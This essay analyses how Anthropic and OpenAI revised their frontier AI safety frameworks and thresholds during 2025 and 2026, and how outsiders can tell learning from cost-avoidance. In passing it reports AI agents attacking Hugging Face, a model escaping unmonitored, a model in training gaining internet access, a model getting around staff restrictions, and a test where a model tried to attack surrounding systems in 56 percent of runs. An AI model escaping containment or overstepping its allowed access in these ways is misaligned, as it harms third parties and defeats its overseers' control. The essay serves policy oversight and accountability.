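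Anthropic's models were getting close to the threshold. The public version of its August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

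At 1.97, the choice of baseline can decide the result. In early November, Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study, read the findings and the July wording and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned public share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

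Anthropic made the threshold harder to cross and then, four months after the last edit, announced that it had crossed the threshold. This counts against the suspicion that the company had edited it to put it out of reach. However, the announcement committed Anthropic mainly to work it had already planned, such as keeping full records of its AI development, researching stronger security and testing its models for misalignment.

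### Anthropic's biological weapons threshold

In March 2025 Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One covered models that could help people with basic technical training, and a new one covered models that could help moderately resourced state programmes. Version 3.0 of its policy replaced them with thresholds for "non-novel" and "novel" chemical and biological weapons, and dropped radiological and nuclear weapons. Williams and Freund found no explanation for this in the policy, but guessed that Anthropic now considered catastrophe from these weapons unlikely. OpenAI had given reasons when it stopped tracking nuclear risks ten months before version 3.0.

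Anthropic revised the "novel" threshold again in May 2026, explaining briefly that the change was meant to track the threat better. It gave the same reason in June for changing its Frontier Compliance Framework. Under the current wording, a model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit. Mowshowitz considers this a reasonable main scenario, but worries that Anthropic now looks only at scarce expertise and ignores other ways a model could help.

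Suppose the same-model test is applied to a model that could greatly speed up a state weapons programme by organising its work, without replacing any of its specialists. The model would probably have crossed the 2025 threshold for state programmes, but it would not cross the current threshold for novel weapons. It might still cross the threshold for non-novel weapons, and Anthropic plans at least ASL-3 protections for both kinds of weapon, so the practical difference may be small. For novel weapons, Anthropic applies the protections to a wider range of uses and also promises to study specific threats and advise policymakers on them.

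The current wording gives outsiders more detail to check. Anthropic explains that "a small number" of specialists means hundreds, and that the harm it has in mind is at least comparable to that of COVID-19. It also compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. Because that date is fixed, the baseline doesn't shift as models improve, as it would with "existing tools". But Anthropic has not published evidence that scarce expertise is the main barrier.

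### What evidence for a higher threshold looks like

To justify a higher biology threshold, a company would need to show that models at the old threshold give people little real help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Both groups worked in a real laboratory on tasks that resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material.

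About 5 percent of the people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial is much better evidence than an exam score. The researchers assigned access to the AI at random, so the groups should have been similar in talent and motivation, and they measured hands-on work.

The percentages correspond to roughly four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed an effect large enough to matter. If AI had doubled the chance of finishing, about ten people would have been expected to finish, against five without it, and chance alone could produce that gap. On one task, growing living cells, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When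 Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical one by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. The trial is therefore good evidence that these models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that they did not help at all.

If Halden had a model from mid-2025 that scored 70 on its exam, it could fairly cite this trial in support of a threshold above 70, but not if the model were released a year later. A newer model might diagnose mistakes that the older ones missed or keep track of a long procedure from start to finish, and people may have become better at using AI. Two models with the same exam score can also differ in abilities that the exam does not measure. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is about well-funded teams with trained scientists, and a trial with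 beginners provides little evidence about them.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had supported an extensive laboratory trial, which it did not name. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. A company that raises its threshold after a null result therefore has to show that the result still holds for its latest model, which probably means repeating at least part of the trial.

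### When a company says it cannot measure a threshold

A company may also drop or rewrite a threshold on the grounds that nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. Sometimes the test really has failed, as when the same model gets very different scores after staff rephrase the questions, or when experts disagree about what the same results mean. In other cases, the test might give a clear answer that the company would rather not act on. Outsiders rarely see the repeated runs that would distinguish these cases, but they can check whether the company complained about the test before a model came close to the threshold, what it did while the result was in doubt, and whether the replacement is any easier to measure.

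Anthropic's first policy required a safety margin so that its tests would give warning well before a model reached a threshold. The margin was a factor of six in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with training efficiency. A year later Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin, and that current techniques could not predict abilities so precisely. It replaced the figure with informal estimates of how abilities would grow. The uncertainty was as good a reason to widen the margin as to drop the figure, although the method does seem to have failed, since nobody else could make such forecasts confidently either.

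By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so those tests could no longer show that the risk was low. They could not show that it was high either. Anthropic had been applying ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution since May 2025, as a company should when its tests can no longer rule out danger.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later.

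The difficulty was probably real. Anthropic had described it when it released the previous model, and had promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for every clearly stronger model. It did so for Opus 4.6. But it could have treated the threshold as crossed, as it had with biology, and written the affirmative case. The replacement threshold hasn't been easier to measure. Anthropic rewrote it in April and again in July, when it acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

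METR's recent work at Anthropic suggests how precisely the acceleration of AI R&D can be estimated. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's findings as progress at roughly twice its earlier pace, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times. That is precise enough to make a figure like Google DeepMind's "2x" useful, but not to determine with confidence which side of it a company is on. Outsiders cannot improve on the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

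Williams and Freund report another reason Anthropic gave for version 3.0. Crossing one of the higher thresholds would have triggered very burdensome safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed it. Anthropic's announcement in November fits this candid argument, because by then the admission had much milder consequences. The argument supports making the consequences less severe, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic also needed a higher threshold.

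## Reading the timing of a narrowed safeguard

A company can keep a risk category and its threshold unchanged but loosen what it must do once a model reaches that threshold. Such changes often come shortly before a release. A company would often make the change then whether its reason was good or bad, so the timing does not prove the motive, though critics tend to treat it as proof.

### Why revisions cluster near a threshold

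Halden's rule requires a filter for any model that scores 60 or higher on the biology exam. While its best model scores 30, Halden doesn't have to do anything to comply, and nobody there has much reason to reread the rule. Then a new model scores 62. Halden's engineers build the filter and discover that it blocks a third of the questions hospital laboratories ask. In the same week, Halden's largest customer threatens to leave if it has to use any filter. Halden exempts business customers and releases the model a few days later.

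Either the engineers' discovery or the customer's threat could explain both the exemption and its timing. Neither would have happened while the models were scoring 30, so someone who knows only that the revision came just before the launch can conclude little more than that the rule had begun to matter.

An early revision can still be a weakened commitment. Halden can often forecast a model's score months before outsiders hear that the model exists, so a change that looks early to the public may have come after that forecast. The most useful date is when the company first expected a model to cross the threshold, but companies seldom publish it.

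### What separates learning from avoidance

Four other facts help more than the date alone.

| Question | Fits a company that learned something | Fits a company avoiding a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Did it apply the old rule first? | It used the rule on a real model, then changed it | It changed the rule before any model had to meet it |
| Which way did the change go? | It tightened the rule, or tightened some parts and loosened others | It loosened the part that the next model would have failed |
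| Did it bear a cost? | It delayed a release or paid for a safeguard in the meantime | It launched on schedule |
| Had anyone noted the problem before? | Staff or outsiders had described it when no model was close | It first came up in the revision |

A company that has never applied a rule can only predict what its effects would have been. If Halden had run its filter for a month, it would know how many legitimate questions the filter blocked and could publish the number.

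Tightening a rule costs money, so competition rarely explains it, although a new law or a public embarrassment might. A large revision can tighten ten commitments and loosen the one that matters for the next launch, so readers need to check whether each commitment was tightened or loosened.

A company that chooses to delay its launch cares about something besides the launch. But a release can also slip because the product isn't finished, and outsiders usually learn from the company itself what it gave up by delaying.

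An earlier complaint about the rule is especially useful evidence, because whoever made it is very unlikely to have had this model in mind. The lack of an earlier complaint is weaker evidence, since people may not have thought hard about the rule until they had to follow it.

### Anthropic's security standard in May 2025

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards have two parts. One limits how customers can use a model, and the other, the ASL-3 Security Standard, protects the model's weights from theft. Anthropic narrowed the Security Standard in May 2025.

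| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic publishes version 2.0 of its policy, with non-binding plans for ASL-3 security |
| 31 March 2025 | Version 2.1 changes some capability thresholds |
| 14 May 2025 | Version 2.2 changes which insiders the security standard has to stop |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 |

Anthropic called version 2.2 a "minor revision". It amended a footnote to exclude "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" from the standard, which had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". An insider now has to meet only one of the two descriptions to be excluded, rather than both, and no longer has to be "highly" sophisticated.

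| Person trying to steal the weights | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| A brilliant engineer working for a foreign intelligence service | Outside the standard | Outside the standard |
| An office manager whom a foreign government is blackmailing | Inside | Outside |
| A skilled engineer with a grudge, acting alone | Inside | Outside |
| An office manager with a grudge, acting alone | Inside | Inside |

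A company that names one narrow exception to a rule normally implies that the rule covers everyone else, although Anthropic's use of the word "explicitly" makes it possible to argue that the standard was never meant to stop the people in the middle two rows.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, objected within days of the release. He pointed out that Anthropic counted any employee with access to systems that process the weights as a sophisticated insider. Outsiders did not know how many employees had that access, and he thought it could be a large share of the technical staff. He also doubted that Anthropic could exclude those employees from the standard and still stop criminal gangs, as the standard was supposed to do, because hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account. He objected most to the timing, since Anthropic had weakened the standard just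 before it had to meet it.

According to Greenblatt, Anthropic's reason was that theft added little to the risk at the two thresholds that then called for ASL-3, the lower one for weapons and the one for automating a junior researcher's job. This is partly plausible, because an amateur who wants help with a weapon is unlikely to have an accomplice with access to Anthropic's servers. But the argument applies to theft in general, so it is hard to see why the standard should stop criminal hackers. If theft matters enough to stop them, Anthropic needed a separate argument about insiders.

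Anthropic could fairly call the change minor if the old wording was close to unworkable. Some employees have to handle the weights to do their jobs, and stopping a skilled employee from copying them is among the harder problems in computer security. Anthropic also disclosed the edit by publishing a redline. It adopted ASL-3 for Opus 4 as a precaution, without establishing that the model had crossed the threshold. A company trying only to save money could have argued that the standard did not apply yet.

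The earlier record is less helpful to Anthropic. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to require several people's approval for access to the weights, make that access temporary, set up a programme against insider threats, and have experts simulate attacks by insiders. It apparently expected ASL-3 to deal with much of this danger, and the plans contain no sign that it doubted whether ASL-3 should. Anthropic may have put all these controls in place anyway, but under version 2.2 it no longer had to show that they would stop a skilled insider before it could claim to meet its own standard.

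The answers to three of the four questions suggest that Anthropic was avoiding a cost. It had never released a model under the old wording, the edit loosened the rule, and nobody seems to have published an earlier complaint about it. The evidence on the fourth question, cost, is mixed, because adopting ASL-3 was expensive but the edit made it less so. Most likely, Anthropic reached a deadline with one requirement unmet or in doubt, though it does not appear to have said whether it met the old wording. Even if that is what happened, the new scope could still be the right one.

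Anthropic could have kept the footnote, admitted that it fell short on insiders, and released the model with a date for fixing this. It had admitted a smaller lapse in 2024, when it ran a round of tests late, though it relaxed the testing rule as well. An admission would have been more embarrassing than an edit, but it would have kept the old standard in place.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold in 2026

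OpenAI's case is different because the company announced it would rewrite the rule before doing so. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, if a model reaches the Critical threshold in cyberattacks, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards fit for that level.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's experimental agents attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI pauses some use of its models in research |
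| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical, and pauses the Astra work that falls short of new security controls |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces the rewrite and reports a two-week pause in some training |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had held back |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
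| September, by the 22nd | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 18 November | OpenAI publishes *Managing frontier AI risk* |

### Whether OpenAI halted

OpenAI did not stop developing Astra. It paused only the activities that did not yet meet its stricter controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the day after the company reached its preliminary conclusion. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported that some training and evaluation of Astra met the new requirements and that a significant number of other jobs were still waiting. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described a plan to slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required, although the framework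 uses the word "halt".

OpenAI can use the text to defend itself. The halt applies to a model that has reached the Critical threshold, and on 10 August Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had not yet classified Astra at that level. If OpenAI only forecasts that a model will reach the threshold, version 2 requires extra safeguards during development but not a halt. By the time OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, it had already worked out the safeguards. On this reading, OpenAI had met the condition for ending the halt before the halt could begin.

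The reading is legitimate, but it leaves the rule with very little force. OpenAI decides when to classify a model, so it can leave one at "cannot rule out" until the safeguards are ready and never have to halt. In other cases it has been stricter, treating models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had. If it had done the same with Astra, the halt would have begun on 7 August.

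The two-week pause doesn't fill the gap. OpenAI later said the pause came after the Hugging Face incident in July but gave no dates, so some or all of it may have come before OpenAI had any finding about Astra. OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before it publicly confirmed that the current model was Critical.

OpenAI therefore followed its rule for models that might become Critical, and arguably the wording of its rule for models that already are Critical. But it did not halt development in the sense most people would understand.

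A partial pause may well have been the better policy. A complete halt could have stopped both the tests that showed how dangerous Astra was and the training that made it safer. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first. These are good reasons for a rule that pauses everything except safety work in secure conditions. But OpenAI acted on something like that rule while the published rule was still in force.

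### When the Critical safeguards appeared

Version 2 describes security controls and safeguards for the High threshold in an appendix. It has no equivalent for the Critical threshold, only a promise to halt until one exists. The Alignment Forum post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* calls this condition for resuming "completely circular", because OpenAI may resume once it meets a standard it has yet to write. It recommends that companies publish such criteria before they decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

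OpenAI wrote its standard that summer. On 18 August, it reported that over the previous weeks it had defined stronger security requirements and begun to implement them. The requirements included stricter isolation for any job that runs model-written code, and network controls designed so that one breach would not be enough to reach the internet. On 1 September, OpenAI said that safeguards at the Critical level must prevent malicious people from using the model to exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes by itself.

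So OpenAI specified the safeguards between July and 1 September. The public first saw the full aims in the same post where OpenAI confirmed Astra's level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. No outsider could object to the standard before OpenAI applied it.

The test results in that post are encouraging. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations where the models could attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of tests and Astra never did. But the post doesn't state a passing score, so a reader can't tell whether 91.5 percent comfortably met a standard of 85 percent or fell short of one of 95 percent, with other protections making up the difference.

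OpenAI had made a similar decision earlier in the summer. According to *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, it had stopped its staff from using a model that got around its restrictions, then restored access weeks later under new monitoring. When OpenAI tested the new monitoring on earlier cases of misbehaviour, it caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI judged the misses to be low in severity. The post's wider complaint is that frameworks contain figures for when a company must act but almost none for when it may resume. A company that writes its conditions for resuming while a model is on hold knows more than it did before, but it also has more to gain from easy conditions.

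### Whether the halt should have begun in July

Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune on 25 July, quoted several critics who thought OpenAI had already passed the Critical threshold before it tested Astra. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought a model involved in the Hugging Face incident looked "awfully like" one that met the Critical criteria. Tyler Johnson, who founded the Midas Project, thought a plain reading supported the same conclusion. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions on this but promised a technical report. On 7 August, OpenAI said it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, but did not explain in that statement why the July attack fell short of Critical.

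A model crosses the threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. Johnson acknowledged that the first condition might require something more serious than the July attack, such as deep control of a computer's operating system.

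OpenAI's later evidence about Astra fits that stricter reading. OpenAI reported that the model broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and gained full administrative control of a well-defended operating system. If Critical requires that much, OpenAI could consistently place the July models below the line and Astra above it. The critics have a better case on the second way of crossing the line, because it does not depend on the severity of the flaws. OpenAI's account of Astra does little to answer that case.

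If the critics were right, the halt rule should have applied in July, to models for which OpenAI had no Critical safeguards. The company would then have recognised that a model had crossed the threshold only when it had nearly finished the required safeguards. That timing is suspicious, but an honest company's timing could look much the same if Astra really was the first model to cross.

### A rewrite still unpublished in December

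OpenAI said it rewrote the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. It wanted an approach that went beyond the existing document and connected its safeguards across training and release. OpenAI had already expected in April 2025 to make such an update, which counts in its favour because it shows that the need wasn't invented for Astra. But the company then let sixteen months pass and missed its own deadline, which was the arrival of the first Critical model.

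OpenAI released Astra under the old text. In the system card, OpenAI (2026) described Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability under the Preparedness Framework. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the written safety arguments that OpenAI thinks companies should produce before continuing a frontier training run. OpenAI added that it was still working on a framework to codify these guidelines.

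*Managing frontier AI risk*, which followed in November, describes OpenAI's practices but does not replace the Preparedness Framework. According to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the document divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's staff and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. By early December 2026, OpenAI did not appear to have published a new version of the framework.

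There is no new text yet to compare with the old one, so nobody can call the rewrite a weakening. OpenAI's actions in the meantime mostly point towards tightening. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it paid for the extended monitoring. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted to reporters that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped in July because it had underestimated what that model could do. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities.

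OpenAI also limited what it could sell. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A company that cared only about its launch would have avoided inconveniencing its customers. Still, OpenAI went from its first warning to a release in under seven weeks, so the sacrifice was real but not enormous.

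The September pause is better evidence, because by then OpenAI had already judged Astra ready for release. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring detected that a model in training had gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, though no published rule seems to have required this. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company said this decision put it at a competitive disadvantage.

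The same episode shows why practices announced in a post need checking too. In August, OpenAI had set an expectation that staff would pause any activity that triggered an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In September, the monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job ran for roughly another two and a half hours. If the August rule covered this alert, OpenAI missed its own limit by about two hours. It has since made jobs stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and has built a system that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

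The Financial Times reported in August that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the staff who apply the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but if the newspaper's is, OpenAI lost its specialists just before its most important decision under the framework.

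When the new version appears, the first thing to check will be how it treats the halt. If it requires OpenAI to pause only the work that falls short of its security controls, that would be weaker than "halt further development", but better supported than Anthropic's footnote was. OpenAI would have tried the partial pause on a real model, at some loss to itself, and could publish what it learned. The case for the change would be much weaker if the new version also left out any standard for resuming.

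The old promise may already have lost most of its force for cyberattacks. It requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified safeguards for the Critical level, and the company can now argue that it has. A more capable successor to Astra would still need adequate safeguards during development but would not necessarily trigger a halt. The promise also covers biological and chemical weapons and AI self-improvement, and the safeguards specified for Astra would not obviously satisfy it in those areas.

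## When the reason given is what rivals are doing

Some companies say openly that they have loosened a commitment because of competition. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy without the old pause commitment, arguing that a company that stops alone leaves the lead to less careful developers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not gone as far, but both have clauses that let them consider rivals' safeguards when setting their own. In these cases, readers don't need to look for signs of competitive pressure, but they do have to judge whether the company's argument is sound.

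### What version 3.0 replaced

Williams and Freund recall that Anthropic used to call its policy a "public commitment". The company promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic could release a model only if the model's abilities were well short of the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place.

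Anthropic had hoped this promise would push its staff to build safeguards in time and encourage other companies to adopt similar policies. In its view, both largely happened. Staff built better filters to block questions about biological weapons because the policy required them, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within months. Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would convince others of the danger, and that governments would be coordinating by the time the required safeguards were too much for one company. Neither happened. The thresholds were too ambiguous to persuade outsiders, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

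Anthropic had promised to build safeguards that it might not be able to build alone. It could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Instead, it separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do.

| | Before version 3.0 | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
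| If required safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses | Anthropic makes no promise to pause |
| If rivals are less careful | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, as an exception | Anthropic starts from a lower level, and goes higher if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
| Protection of future models against theft by governments | A company commitment | A recommendation to the industry |
| ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |

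Anthropic also promised two new kinds of document. One is the Risk Report, which describes what the company's models can do, how they could cause harm, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. These reports cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use, and they have to explain any gap between the company's practice and its recommendations to the industry. Outsiders review them in some circumstances.

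Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a list of public goals that the company describes as ambitious but achievable, not as hard commitments. One goal was to find ways past its own chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for doing so through its bug bounty programme. The target date was January 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed in October 2026. Another goal, which Anthropic reported achieving by April, was to launch several "moonshot" security projects, which is less impressive because launching a project is much easier than finishing one. Anthropic sets these goals and judges whether it has met them.

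Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had never properly defined the safeguards for its higher levels. It replaced a strong promise about vague safeguards with weaker promises about specific ones.

### A reassessment of what one company can do

Anthropic did not argue that the danger had shrunk. It still recommends that, at certain thresholds, every developer give a strong argument that its model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has said he was mainly correcting design flaws. He did not think current models posed a high risk of catastrophe, and he had known for some time that strong regulation was unlikely.

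Reassessing the danger requires different evidence from reassessing what one company can do about it. Suppose a rival of Halden starts selling a model that scores 65 on the biology exam and has no filter. Halden might say that a model scoring 65 is less dangerous than it had thought, which a laboratory study could support. Or it might say that its own filter no longer protects anyone, because people who want dangerous help will go to the rival. To check the second claim, an outsider would need to know how good the rival's model is at biology, whether it really has no filter, and how easily people can get access to it, none of which a laboratory study of Halden's model would show.

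The second reason also leaves the danger as serious as before. If Halden releases its model without the filter, it may be adding to a risk that it still considers unacceptable, and it should admit this. Version 3.0 partly addresses this problem by requiring Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, to approve the Risk Report if the company decides to proceed partly because its model adds little to existing risk.

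Anthropic's evidence about what it could do alone was weaker than it first appears. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considers its highest security level, SL5, "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. But according to Williams and Freund, the standard Anthropic moved from its own commitments to its industry recommendations was SL4, one level lower. Anthropic offered SL5 only to illustrate the difficulty, but an estimate of what SL4 would require and how long it would take would have helped readers. Karnofsky gives a rough estimate. He expected models to need protection against state-backed attackers within about two years, and saw no plausible way to achieve it in that time without drastically slowing development, potentially for years.

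### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's main argument has five premises:

1. If Anthropic pauses, its rivals will carry on.
2. The pause will last long enough for them to take the lead.
3. They are less careful than Anthropic.
4. A careful company at the front reduces the total risk, through its safety research and its influence on others.
5. The pause itself will not persuade rivals or governments to do much.

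A pause removes the risk that Anthropic's new models would have added (A), but it also ends the reduction in risk that Anthropic achieves by being at the front (B). It may also reduce the risk by prompting others to take more care (C). Pausing increases the total risk only if B is greater than A + C. If A is 0.5 percentage points, B is 0.8 and C is zero, the pause increases the risk by 0.3 points. If C is 0.4 instead, the pause reduces the risk by 0.1 points.

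Anthropic does not appear to have published figures for any of these, and nobody could measure them with much confidence, but there is some evidence about each premise.

In February 2026 it was reasonable to expect that rivals would continue if one company paused. Karnofsky thought that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity. That summer, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped together. None of them had promised to slow or pause before the others did.

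Events since then have been more mixed. Nolan (2026) reported on 2 September, in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that Anthropic had paused some of its reinforcement learning after OpenAI announced a similar pause in August. OpenAI's pause may not have caused Anthropic's, because AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during testing, which gave Anthropic its own reason to pause. But the episode shows that a rival will not always speed up when another company stops. The best evidence would be what rivals do in the weeks after a pause, such as whether they bring forward releases or start larger training runs.

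Whether rivals would take the lead depends on how long the pause lasts. A company six months ahead can stop for six weeks and stay in front, but it would lose its lead if it had to wait years for security that could keep out governments. Anthropic has since postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. It is too early to know how far this will set the company back or whether its rivals will do the same.

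Anthropic's chief executive announced the release pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also calls pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Amodei wants companies to slow down, with laws to govern the pace, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. So Anthropic no longer treats every delay of its own as self-defeating, if it ever did.

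How much less careful the new leader would be depends on which company it is. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic scored 2.66 out of 4.3 for safety, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and xAI 0.65. If these scores are a reliable guide, losing the lead to OpenAI would matter much less than losing it to xAI. Karnofsky did not name the companies he had in mind. Almost any developer can also believe it is the careful one, and if several reason this way, none of them will stop.

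Anthropic has some evidence that a careful company at the front improves the others. Rivals copied the frameworks, and Anthropic says some companies have also adopted similar filters against biological weapons. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take more interest in the practice. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can still have some influence from behind.

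If Anthropic counts rivals copying its good practices as a reason to stay in front, it must also consider that they may copy its retreats. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would treat version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding Risk Reports or anything similar.

Commentators disagree most about whether a pause would persuade anyone. Karnofsky thought that in the politics of early 2026 a lone pause would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money and hire staff. He added that a company is more convincing when it proposes a truce from a winning position. Williams and Freund thought a pause would have been a credible signal that could have spurred others to act. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, goes further and would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show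 China that the United States was serious. He would then try to negotiate an international slowdown and, if the talks failed, resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

No company has tried a long pause, so any evidence is indirect. Anthropic committed, on its own, to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Amodei reports that the White House has since advocated similar steps across the industry. Giving this access is a much smaller sacrifice than a pause, and the government may have had its own reasons, but its response suggests that American politics had become more receptive since February.

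The argument is a good reason to drop an open-ended promise to wait for safeguards that no company can build alone, but a much weaker reason to drop every promise to pause. Anthropic could have promised, for example, to stop for three months, publish its evidence and ask rivals and governments to respond. It would have risked much less of its lead and would have learned whether some of its premises were true. Karnofsky answers that a lone pause might well be right one day, but he has little confidence that anyone can specify the conditions in advance, because they depend on the politics of the time and on what evidence would convince people.

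### How firm the old promise was

Anthropic's defenders say the pause commitment always had conditions. In 2023, Karnofsky worked with METR to develop the idea of policies like this one, and METR's first description of them allowed a company to keep going if others rushed ahead. A company that kept going was supposed to tell its staff, its board and governments that its development was no longer safe.

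Anthropic's own exception was narrower at first. Williams and Freund quote the first version, which refers to an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It promised that it would then put significant effort into urging the US government to regulate the risk.

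Readers of the 2024 policy could learn from a footnote that Anthropic might not pause if its rivals did not. The 2023 policy's exception was for a global emergency, and an ordinary rival with a weaker filter would hardly count as one, so its readers had no such warning. Critics said Anthropic had made its promise sound more binding than it was. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it, and Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for it.

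The impression matters because people may have relied on it. Amodei says many employees joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. He doesn't say the practice was the pause commitment, but some of them probably had it in mind. American courts expect an agency to explain a reversal more fully when people have relied on the old policy. Anthropic explained the main change at length, but Zhu found that its account left many smaller changes unidentified.

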